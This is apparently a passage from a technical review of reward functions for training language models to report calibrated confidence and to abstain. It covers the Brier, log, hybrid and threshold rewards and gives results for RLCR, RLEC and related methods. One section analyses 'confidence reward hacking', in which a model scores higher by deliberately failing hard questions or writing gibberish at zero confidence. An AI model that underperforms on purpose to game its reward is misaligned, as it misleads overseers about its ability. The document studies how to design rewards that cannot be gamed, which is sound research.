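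$$W(p) = \frac{2p + p^2}{3}.$$

An improvement from 5% to 10% then adds 0.036, nearly five times as much as under equal weights.

They also proposed a "margin-separated" reward, in which every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0:

$$f(c) = 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr], \qquad g(c) = -\beta_2 c^2.$$

The two positive constants set how strongly confidence affects the reward for correct and wrong answers. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero shows that the best report is

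$$c = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}.$$

This equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model that is right half the time gets the highest expected reward by stating 33% confidence. When both constants equal $\beta$, the reward is $1+\beta$ times accuracy minus $\beta$ times the Brier loss. At $\beta = 0.5$, this is 1.5 times the reward that subtracts one third of the Brier loss from accuracy. When it is proper, the margin-separated reward is therefore another way of giving accuracy more weight.

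### Why the log score fails

For the log score with $\lambda = 1$,

$$W(p) = p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad W'(p) = 1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The derivative is negative until $p/(1-p)$ reaches $1/e$, at $p = 1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$, so a better answer earns less below that point. $W$ then rises but stays below zero until $p \approx 0.648$. This table compares the expected rewards of honest attempts under the three schemes. In each scheme, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

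| Chance of being right | Brier, equal weight | Brier, double weight | Log, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 |
| 25% | 0.063 | −0.125 | −0.312 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 | −0.193 |
| 75% | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.575 |

Under the equal-weight log reward, a model that would solve a problem half the time loses 0.193 on average by trying. It gets a higher reward by writing "Unknown" and stating zero confidence, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking.

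A model can raise its reward by giving up on a question in only some of its responses, a mixed strategy that Tan and colleagues describe. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time when it tries. If it makes a real attempt in 40% of its responses, writes gibberish in the rest, and always states 10% confidence, it is right 10% of the time and perfectly calibrated. Its average reward is −0.225, compared with −0.312 for always making a real attempt. Stating 25% confidence on the real attempts and 0% on the gibberish raises the average to −0.125, and writing only gibberish raises it to 0.

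The incentive applies only to questions below the break-even point, so a model may learn to fail at hard questions while it continues to improve at easy ones. Overall accuracy could even rise, making the problem difficult to notice.

Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the affected range but never removes it. For the log score, the condition becomes

$$\lambda \ge \ln\frac{1-p}{p},$$

and the right-hand side grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The next table shows two thresholds for each weight. Below the turning point, a slightly better answer earns less than a slightly worse one. Below the break-even point, an honest attempt earns less than a certain failure.

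| Accuracy weight $\lambda$ | Turning point | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.012% |

A weight of 5 would be enough if the model had at least a 2% chance of getting each training question right. But sets of difficult mathematics problems often include some that a small model almost never solves, and the model would still have an incentive to give up on those.

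### Clipping and a smaller log term

The log score is a problem because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Clipping the confidence to between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ caps the difference between the two losses at $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, so any $\lambda$ at least that large satisfies the condition.

With $\lambda = 1$ and the clipping limit of 0.001 used in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al.), the reward is almost as easy to game as it is without clipping. An honest attempt with a 25% chance of success still earns −0.312 on average, while a certain failure earns −0.001 instead of 0. The accuracy weight would have to be at least $\ln 999 = 6.91$ to remove the incentive to fail. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this problem by not training the answers.

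Tan and colleagues reduce the weight of the log term to $k = 1/\ln 202 \approx 0.188$, which corresponds to $\lambda \approx 5.31$:

$$f(c) = 1 + \frac{\ln c}{\ln 202}, \qquad g(c) = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln 202}.$$

With this weight, $W$ rises at every $p$ above 1/203, or about 0.5%. The paper describes the scheme as safe over that range, which is true if the model can choose only among answers and confidences within it. If the model could also state a confidence of exactly zero, an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0, and honest attempts with less than about a 1.3% chance of success would earn less than 0 on average.

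The confidence scale in their experiments rules this out. The model writes a whole number $n$ from 0 to 100, and the program converts it to $(n+0.5)/101$. The lowest possible confidence is therefore 1/202, just above the turning point. For other scales, Tan and colleagues suggest clipping confidence to the range from 1/203 to 202/203.

Wu, Liu and colleagues had already derived a reward of the same form by averaging over the confidence thresholds at which different users would want an answer. With the clipping limit set to 1/203, their reward equals that of Tan and colleagues plus a small constant, which makes no difference under GRPO.

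The smaller weight also weakens the incentive to be calibrated. If the guesser who is right 25% of the time claims 90% confidence instead of 25%, its expected reward falls by 1.191 under the full log score, 0.224 under the reduced one, and 0.423 under the equal-weight Brier score. For small errors in confidence, the reduced log score penalises the model less than the Brier score does when the true probability is between about 11% and 89%, and more outside that range.

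### The Brier-log hybrid

Another solution keeps the log penalty for confident mistakes and removes the one for hesitant successes. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, introduced the following formula to evaluate how well a model's confidence helps users decide when to accept its answers:

$$f(c) = c, \qquad g(c) = c + \ln(1-c).$$

Tan and colleagues use a training reward they call the Brier-log hybrid. At 90% confidence, a correct answer receives 0.9 and a wrong one receives −1.403. At 99%, the rewards are 0.99 and −3.615.

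The expected reward for stating $c$ is $c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$. Its derivative, $1 - (1-p)/(1-c)$, is zero only at $c = p$, so honest confidence earns the most. The expected reward of an honest report is

$$W(p) = p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

with derivative $-\ln(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ above zero. A better answer therefore always earns more.

The hybrid can be written as a composite reward with $\lambda = 1$, where the loss is $1-c$ for a correct answer and $-c-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The ordinary log score gives an infinite penalty to a correct answer at zero confidence and to a wrong answer at full confidence. Only the first penalty can make a wrong answer earn more reward than a correct one, and the hybrid limits it to 1. The hybrid also shows that a scoring rule need not be bounded to work in a composite reward, although Damani and colleagues state their theorem for bounded rules.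 Only the difference $S(p,1) - S(p,0)$ needs an upper limit. For the hybrid, this difference is $1 + \ln(1-p)$, which never exceeds 1.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues contrast this asymmetry with the log score, under which a correct answer at 10% confidence and a wrong one at 90% both score −2.303. The hybrid gives the correct answer 0.1 and the wrong one −1.403.

At low confidence, the hybrid is close to half the equal-weight Brier reward, hence its name. It therefore gives even less incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds only 0.004 to the expected reward.

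*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that one wrong result with near-certain confidence can dominate the whole score, which is also a weakness of the log score. In tests by Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 11.7% of AIME problems correctly and had an average score of −5.06. A model that stated zero confidence in every answer would have averaged 0.

The same effect can distort a training update. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses are correct at 90% confidence and 8 are wrong at 30%. GRPO gives the correct responses an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one of the wrong responses instead has 99.9% confidence, its reward is −5.91 and its advantage is −3.71. The advantage of the correct responses falls to +0.52, and that of the other wrong responses shrinks to −0.07. The update therefore strongly discourages the one overconfident mistake but barely discourages the other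 seven. Clipping confidence at the top of the scale would limit this effect without creating an incentive to answer wrongly.

### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan and colleagues give a general test for any pair of smooth reward functions $f$ and $g$. They require that honest confidence is always among the best reports and that the expected reward of an honest report never falls as the chance of being right increases. Their theorem states that a pair has these properties for all probabilities above some value $a$ if and only if it meets three conditions:

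1. The ratios $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal at every confidence. Their common value is $h(c)$.
2. $h(c)$ is never positive.
3. Just above $a$, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence.

The first condition holds because reporting the true probability $p$ must maximise the expected reward. The expected reward $pf(c) + (1-p)g(c)$ must therefore have zero slope at $c = p$, so $pf'(p) = -(1-p)g'(p)$, which rearranges to the two equal ratios. The slope at any other confidence is then $(c-p)h(c)$. If $h$ is negative, the slope is positive below $p$ and negative above it, so the expected reward has a single peak at $p$. The third condition requires that $W' = f - g$ is not negative. It needs checking only at the bottom of the range because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises.

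The Brier-log hybrid passes the test for the full range, with $a = 0$. Its derivatives are $f'(c) = 1$ and $g'(c) = -c/(1-c)$. Dividing the first by $c-1$ and the second by $c$ gives the same result:

$$h(c) = -\frac{1}{1-c}.$$

This is negative at every confidence below 1. As $c$ approaches zero, both rewards approach zero, so the third condition also holds. Because $h$ is strictly negative, reporting confidence honestly is the only optimal strategy, and a better answer always earns more.

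The log reward with equal weight meets the first two conditions, with $h(c) = -1/(c(1-c))$, but fails the third. As stated confidence approaches zero, the reward for a correct answer falls towards minus infinity while the reward for a wrong one approaches zero. An accuracy reward alone meets the conditions in a weaker sense. Its $h$ is zero everywhere, so failing on purpose never increases the reward, but the reward is the same for every stated confidence.

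Tan and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of Damani and colleagues' theorem, because it allows the bonus for a correct answer to vary with confidence. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since any pair that meets the first two conditions can be written as a constant accuracy reward minus a proper loss, as the hybrid was above. In practice, the new version makes it easy to check a proposed reward and shows how to construct new ones. A developer can choose any continuous negative function for $h$ whose integral from zero is finite, integrate to obtain $f$ and $g$, and add constants that keep $f$ at or above $g$ at zero confidence.

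The conditions also cover models that can output only certain probabilities, such as whole percentages. If the true probability lies between two permitted values, outputting one of those two earns the highest expected reward.

### Bias towards over- or underconfidence

All strictly proper rewards have the same best report, but they differ in what they charge for missing it. If a model states $c$ when the truth is $p$, its expected loss of reward is

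$$\int_p^c (x-p)\,|h(x)|\,dx.$$

The function $|h|$ therefore weights the part of the scale between the truth and the report. If the weight increases with confidence, the reward penalises overstating a probability more than understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias, because understating is the safer error. If the weight decreases with confidence, the reward has an overconfidence bias.

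The equal-weight Brier reward has a constant weight and no bias. The hybrid's weight, $1/(1-c)$, rises steeply towards certainty, so the hybrid is biased towards underconfidence. The direction of the log score's bias depends on whether the model is usually right or usually wrong, so the log score has no fixed place in the ordering.

Tan and colleagues construct two families of rewards to fill the gaps. Overconfidence-$k$ has a weight proportional to $1/(1/k + c)$, which is largest at low confidence. Underconfidence-$k$ has a weight proportional to $1/(1/k + 1 - c)$, which is largest at high confidence. When $k$ is close to zero, both are almost the same as the Brier reward. As $k$ grows, Underconfidence-$k$ approaches the hybrid, and Overconfidence-$k$ approaches the plain accuracy reward. The next table lists five schemes from the overconfident end to the underconfident end, with the expected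 loss of reward from two errors for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Reward | Cost of claiming 90% | Cost of claiming 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier, equal weight | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The accuracy reward does not penalise overconfidence or underconfidence, so by the formal definition it has no bias. Tan and colleagues still put it at the overconfident end because it is the limit of the Overconfidence-$k$ family.

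These biases affect a model only when its stated confidence misses the confidence it aims for, not when it merely lacks information about the questions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence lands at random 10 points above or below its target. Under the Brier reward, the best target is still 70%. Under the hybrid, it is about 67%, because the hybrid penalises reports that are too high more than reports that are too low. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, trained models largely followed the predicted order, with less overconfidence towards the hybrid end.

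## Setting the penalty by a confidence threshold

Developers may find it hard to choose among the Brier reward, the hybrid and the other safe rewards from their formulas alone, but they often have a clearer idea of how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring scheme that starts from this harm, expressed as a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention such as "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$.

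### A single threshold

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above $t$, so a model earns more by answering than by abstaining only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With $t = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2. With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The model with a 60% chance now loses 3 points on average, while one with a 95% chance gains 0.5. With $t = 0$, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so the reward is ordinary accuracy and the model has an incentive to guess.

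Any fixed penalty also implies a threshold, equal to the penalty divided by one plus the penalty. The exam correction for guessing sets the threshold at $1/m$ on a question with $m$ options. This is the success rate of a blind guess, so skipping is never better than answering.

### Averaging over thresholds

Users have different thresholds $t$. A model that states its confidence $c$ can serve all of them, because each user can accept only the answers with $c \ge t$. The developer can then reward the model with the average result over all users.

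Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues spread the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1. Only users with thresholds up to $c$ accept the answer, so the average rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c 1\,dt = c, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = c + \ln(1-c).$$

This is the Brier-log hybrid. Its logarithm comes from the strictest users, for whom the penalty for an error grows without limit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all twelve models the researchers tested had negative average scores, so a group of users with evenly spread thresholds would have done better to ignore every answer.

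Multiplying all the rewards at a given threshold by $1-t$ keeps them bounded. A correct answer then earns $1-t$, a wrong one earns $-t$, and the model should still answer only when $p$ is above $t$. The even average becomes

$$f(c) = \int_0^c (1-t)\,dt = \frac{1-(1-c)^2}{2}, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c t\,dt = -\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that doubling both gives exactly the accuracy reward minus the Brier score. Wu, Liu and colleagues had obtained the same reward without the factor of 2, because they scaled the rewards at each threshold to range from −1 to 1.

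These averages are proper scoring rules because an honest report gives every user the right advice. If the model states $c = p$, the users who accept the answer are those who gain from it on average. Overstating the probability adds users with thresholds between $p$ and $c$, who lose on average, and understating it turns away users who would have gained. The model also has no incentive to fail on purpose, because an honestly labelled answer is worth either zero or $(p-t)/(1-t)$ to each user, and neither value falls as $p$ rises. Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for any continuous, non-negative weighting of the thresholds, provided the integrals are finite. If every threshold has some weight, any dishonest report scores lower on average than the honest one.

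### The error costs behind a composite reward

Tan and colleagues also prove a converse: any smooth reward that cannot be gamed at any probability is a weighted average of threshold rewards, plus one constant for correct answers and another for wrong ones. The constant for correct answers is at least as large as the constant for wrong ones. The difference between them acts as an additional accuracy reward, which is the threshold reward at $t = 0$ and represents users who want an answer however unlikely it is to be right.

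The weights in a composite reward therefore imply a mix of users. This table gives the mix for five rewards, using the bounded scale.

| Reward | Implied weight on thresholds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | All at 0 |
| Accuracy minus one third of the Brier score | Half at 0, half spread evenly |
| Accuracy minus the Brier score | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | Proportional to $1/(1-t)$, heaviest on strict users |
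| Clipped log score plus just enough accuracy reward | Proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$, heaviest at both ends |

A Brier weight of 2 corresponds to a negative weight at $t = 0$. The reward then penalises the model for helping users who want an answer however unsure the model is, so it can score higher by deliberately failing.

Wu, Liu and colleagues chose the weighting in the last row to emphasise users who want every answer and users who accept almost no errors. With a clipping limit of 0.001, a third of the weight falls on thresholds below 1% or above 99%. Without clipping, the weight on thresholds near zero is infinite, so no finite accuracy reward can make the log score safe.

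The equal-weight Brier reward gives a user who would accept an answer with a 5% chance of being right as much weight as one who insists on 95%. Few products have such a mix of users, so the weight could be concentrated on realistic thresholds. But if all of it lies above 0.7, the model gets no extra reward for raising its chance of success on a hard question from 10% to 60%.

### Training at a fixed threshold

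Stating the penalty in the prompt has had little effect on models that were not trained with it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, they should have answered only when at least 99% sure.

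The TruthRL method of Wei and colleagues applies the same penalty of 1 to every wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. Without documents to consult, their Llama model trained with this penalty answered 38.7% of the CRAG questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 45.0%. After accuracy-only training, it answered 57.2% incorrectly. With documents, the model trained with the penalty answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, compared with 60.3% and 39.5% after accuracy-only training.

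On average across four sets of questions with documents, the penalty reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and correct ones from 52.2% to 44.4%. The drop in correct answers may reflect fewer lucky guesses or a loss of ability. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not report how the model performs when it has to answer. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the model without documents still guessed too often. Only 34% of the answers it gave were correct, so it would have received a higher reward by abstaining every time.

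Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles about who is lying, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without a penalty was right 84% of the time. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 10 were right in 95%, 97% and over 99% of the answers they gave. On harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

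| Penalty | Threshold | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.4% | 88.6% | near 0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.75% | 95.8% | 34.4% |

The researchers then scored each MATH model at every penalty. At three of the five penalties, the model trained for that penalty scored best. At the other two it did not, but models trained for neighbouring penalties had similar scores.

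A developer can also combine the models by querying the strictest one first and moving to a less strict one after each abstention. On MATH, this method answered 90.0% of problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But it answered the other 10.0% wrong, almost as many as the model trained without a penalty, because the sequence ended with that model.

Other researchers have found it harder to set the threshold through the reward. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes five TruthRL models trained with different rewards for abstaining, equivalent to thresholds of 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The model with a threshold of 0 answered nearly everything. The model with a threshold of 0.05 should have withheld only its least promising answers, but it answered far fewer questions, and the other three behaved much like it.

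### One model for many thresholds

A fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to cover the whole range by drawing a random threshold for each training question, stating it in the prompt and applying the matching penalty. But the trained model abstained about as often at every stated threshold, and it abstained too often even at $t = 0$. Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a range of penalties on MATH. Their single model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

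Wu, Liu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and averaged its reward over a range of thresholds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, measuring calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

| Training reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 70.5% | 0.877 | 0.223 |
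| Even average (accuracy minus Brier) | 75.5% | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| Average weighted towards both ends (clipped log) | 70.1% | 0.894 | 0.075 |

The even average gave the best calibration. The clipped log reward was better at filtering out wrong answers when users applied their thresholds, which fits its emphasis on strict users. But the researchers trained the clipped-log model with GRPO and the others with PPO, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

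Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. On SimpleQA, training with the even average reduced the model's calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. The researchers describe this as comparable to some leading models, and it is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. The error is still large, however, and the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly.

He and colleagues returned to stating the threshold in the prompt and succeeded with a method they call RLEC. They stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO, which had erased most of the difference between thresholds. They also scaled the rewards by a power of $1-t$:

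$$R = \begin{cases} (1-t)^b & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -t(1-t)^{b-1} & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \end{cases}$$

Setting $b = 0$ gives the original threshold reward, and $b = 1$ gives the bounded version. The expected reward for answering is $(1-t)^{b-1}(p-t)$, so the best decision is the same for every $b$.

The value of $b$ matters because the model uses the same parameters at every threshold. At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points with $b = 0$, so questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable. With $b = 1$, it loses only 0.9 points, but the difference between a correct and a wrong answer is then 1 point at every threshold, which weakens the incentive to treat thresholds differently. He and colleagues raised $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, to teach the model to distinguish thresholds early and to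 stabilise it later.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and a version of HotpotQA with some of the necessary passages removed. One training question in ten had a threshold of 0, and the rest had thresholds drawn at random up to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with an accuracy-only reward, TruthRL's reward or the earlier random-threshold method hardly responded to the change.

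Setting a threshold still does not guarantee that accuracy will reach it, since 81% is short of 90%. The shortfall was largest on a verified version of SimpleQA, where accuracy among answered questions was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold.

The evidence for the changing $b$ is mixed. With $b$ fixed at 1, the model never learned to distinguish the thresholds, and with $b$ fixed at 0, its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With $b$ fixed at 0.5, the model distinguished the thresholds only late in training, but it ended up following them slightly better than the model trained with the changing $b$. The researchers preferred the changing $b$ because it preserved slightly more accuracy. They trained each version only once.

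He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, Damani and colleagues' method of training with accuracy minus the Brier score as the reward. An external rule replaced each RLCR answer with an abstention if its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table pools all the test questions. "Shortfall" is the average amount by which accuracy among answered questions fell below the threshold, and "score" is the bounded threshold reward averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

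| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Shortfall (lower is better) | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, 4 billion parameters | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| RLEC, 4 billion parameters | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| RLCR, 30 billion parameters | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| RLEC, 30 billion parameters | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

The smaller RLCR model's shortfall probably does not indicate overconfidence. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero at any threshold where a model answers nothing, so a model that met every other threshold but answered nothing at 0.9 would have a shortfall of exactly 0.9 / 10 = 0.090. The RLCR model has this shortfall on four benchmarks and overall, so it probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on those benchmarks.

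At the larger size, RLEC's higher score came mainly from HotpotQA and two sets of factual questions. RLCR scored higher on MATH, AIME and both sets of science questions. RLEC offers finer control. Its abstention rate on AIME changed smoothly across thresholds 0.01 apart, while the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. However, one RLCR response works for any threshold, whereas RLEC has to generate a new response for each.

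### Abstention and exploration

A model has to attempt a problem to learn how to solve it, but a reward for abstaining may stop it from trying. The threshold reward depends on the model's current chance of success and doesn't account for how much that chance could improve with practice.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts but could learn to solve it reliably. If GRPO samples 16 attempts, there is a 44% chance that none is correct. Any abstention in such a group would earn more than the wrong answers, so the update would favour abstaining. Once half the responses are abstentions, the chance that none is correct rises to about two thirds. Eventually all 16 responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more from the problem. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that a fixed penalty led to it early in training, before the model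 had found enough correct answers.

The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, may not help. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives that the penalty's corrective effect shrinks along with the reward signal as the model stops answering. The paper proposes having the model report a confidence instead of choosing whether to answer, so that it keeps making attempts. Ignoring confidences below a threshold during training would bring the problem back. The paper also finds that accuracy needs more weight than the scoring rule, so equal weighting is not quite enough.

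Experiments suggest that the size of the penalty determines whether a model gets stuck abstaining. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes similar experiments with a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, 70% of the model's answers were correct. In one run the threshold was 0.75, so abstaining initially earned more on average than answering. But the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, and it continued to answer most problems. With a penalty more than three times as large, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

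Some researchers vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for models that search for information, where abstaining takes much less work than a multi-step search. Its method estimates how well the model can answer each question and lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too often.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that TruthRL's threshold stays at 0.5 regardless of the question's difficulty. It proposes a reward for abstaining of 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the incentives on very easy and very hard questions, but the break-even point is still 0.5. A threshold that represents the harm from an error should not depend on difficulty, since a wrong answer can do as much harm on a hard question as on an easy one.

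RLEC's results are the best evidence that a model can learn to abstain without losing much ability. When the prompt set the threshold to 0, the smaller model answered 57.4% of all test questions correctly after RLEC training, compared with 58.2% after accuracy-only training. For the larger model, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. RLEC's training included many questions with low thresholds, at which even an answer that was unlikely to be correct was worth attempting.

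## Measured effects on accuracy and calibration

A reward that a model cannot game in theory can still give poor results in practice, because training only approaches the best strategy and later questions may differ from those used in training. Most of the evidence concerns RLCR, which rewards accuracy minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues proved that a model cannot game this reward, and tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

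### Results on familiar subjects

For each question, an RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, one model gave a wrong name, wrote in its analysis that this person was not well known in the field, and gave a confidence of 0.25. A model trained on accuracy alone gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

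Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses per question and leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

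For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same questions with an accuracy reward and asked for their confidence only at test time. They also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier, which was given the accuracy-trained model's solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The table gives the results for the classifier trained with the log score. The mathematics figures are averages over three test sets.

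| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The differences in accuracy are small, and each HotpotQA figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. RLCR was slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA, and it needs one model instead of two. On mathematics, the classifier was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

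Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA came from no longer expressing full confidence in nearly every answer, as the accuracy-trained model did. That model had a Brier score of 0.37. A model with RLCR's accuracy and a constant confidence of 62% would score 0.235, and RLCR scored 0.21. Distinguishing correct from incorrect answers therefore accounts for only 0.025 of the improvement. This ability helped more on held-out questions with paragraphs missing, as in training, where RLCR had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.247 for a constant confidence.

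### Results on new subjects

Damani and colleagues then tested the HotpotQA models on six other sets of questions and the mathematics models on five.

| Method | HotpotQA-trained: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths-trained: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy reward plus classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
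| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Accuracy-only training increased calibration error on new subjects, while RLCR roughly halved it from its level before training. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was also 2.3 points more accurate than the accuracy-only model, with almost all of the difference coming from two sets of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, accuracy-only training on HotpotQA lowered the model's score from 46.8% to 38.6%, while RLCR lowered it only to 45.4%. RLCR seems to have damaged existing skills less here, although the RLCR model trained on mathematics was 1.6 points less accurate on new subjects than the model trained with the accuracy reward.

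An average ECE of 0.21 is still large, and ECE varied widely between datasets. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it answered only 12% of the questions correctly.

On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy-trained model had an ECE of 0.09, against 0.30 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues reasonably call the accuracy-trained model's good score a spurious correlation. It stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, and on this one it happened to be right 91% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while RLCR's AUROC was 0.73. RLCR was also right 91% of the time, but its confidence was about 30 points too low. Someone who accepted only answers with confidence above 70% would have discarded many correct ones.

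A model's stated confidences can also contradict each other. If it answers "1912" at 70% in some responses and "1915" at 60% in others, the total is 130%, though at most one answer can be right. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. With RLCR, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On new subjects they often exceeded 100%, although less than with the accuracy reward. RLCR doesn't directly penalise these contradictions because it scores each response separately.

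The stated confidences were still useful for voting. When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote.

### The value of the written analysis

RLCR changes both the reward and the response format. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues prompted the RLCR model to skip its analysis at test time and the accuracy-trained model to write an analysis.

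| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens per response | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 62.1% | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy reward with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward has a much larger effect than the analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR keeps most of its advantage and needs fewer than half as many tokens. This test does not show whether a model could learn equally well without writing analyses, because the RLCR model wrote them throughout training.

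A model's written analysis might also have no effect on the confidence it states afterwards. To test whether the analysis contains useful information, the researchers trained classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's responses, with the stated confidence removed. They trained other classifiers on the accuracy-trained model's responses, which contain no analysis. Classifiers trained on the RLCR model's responses did better at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the two kinds performed about equally at 7 billion.

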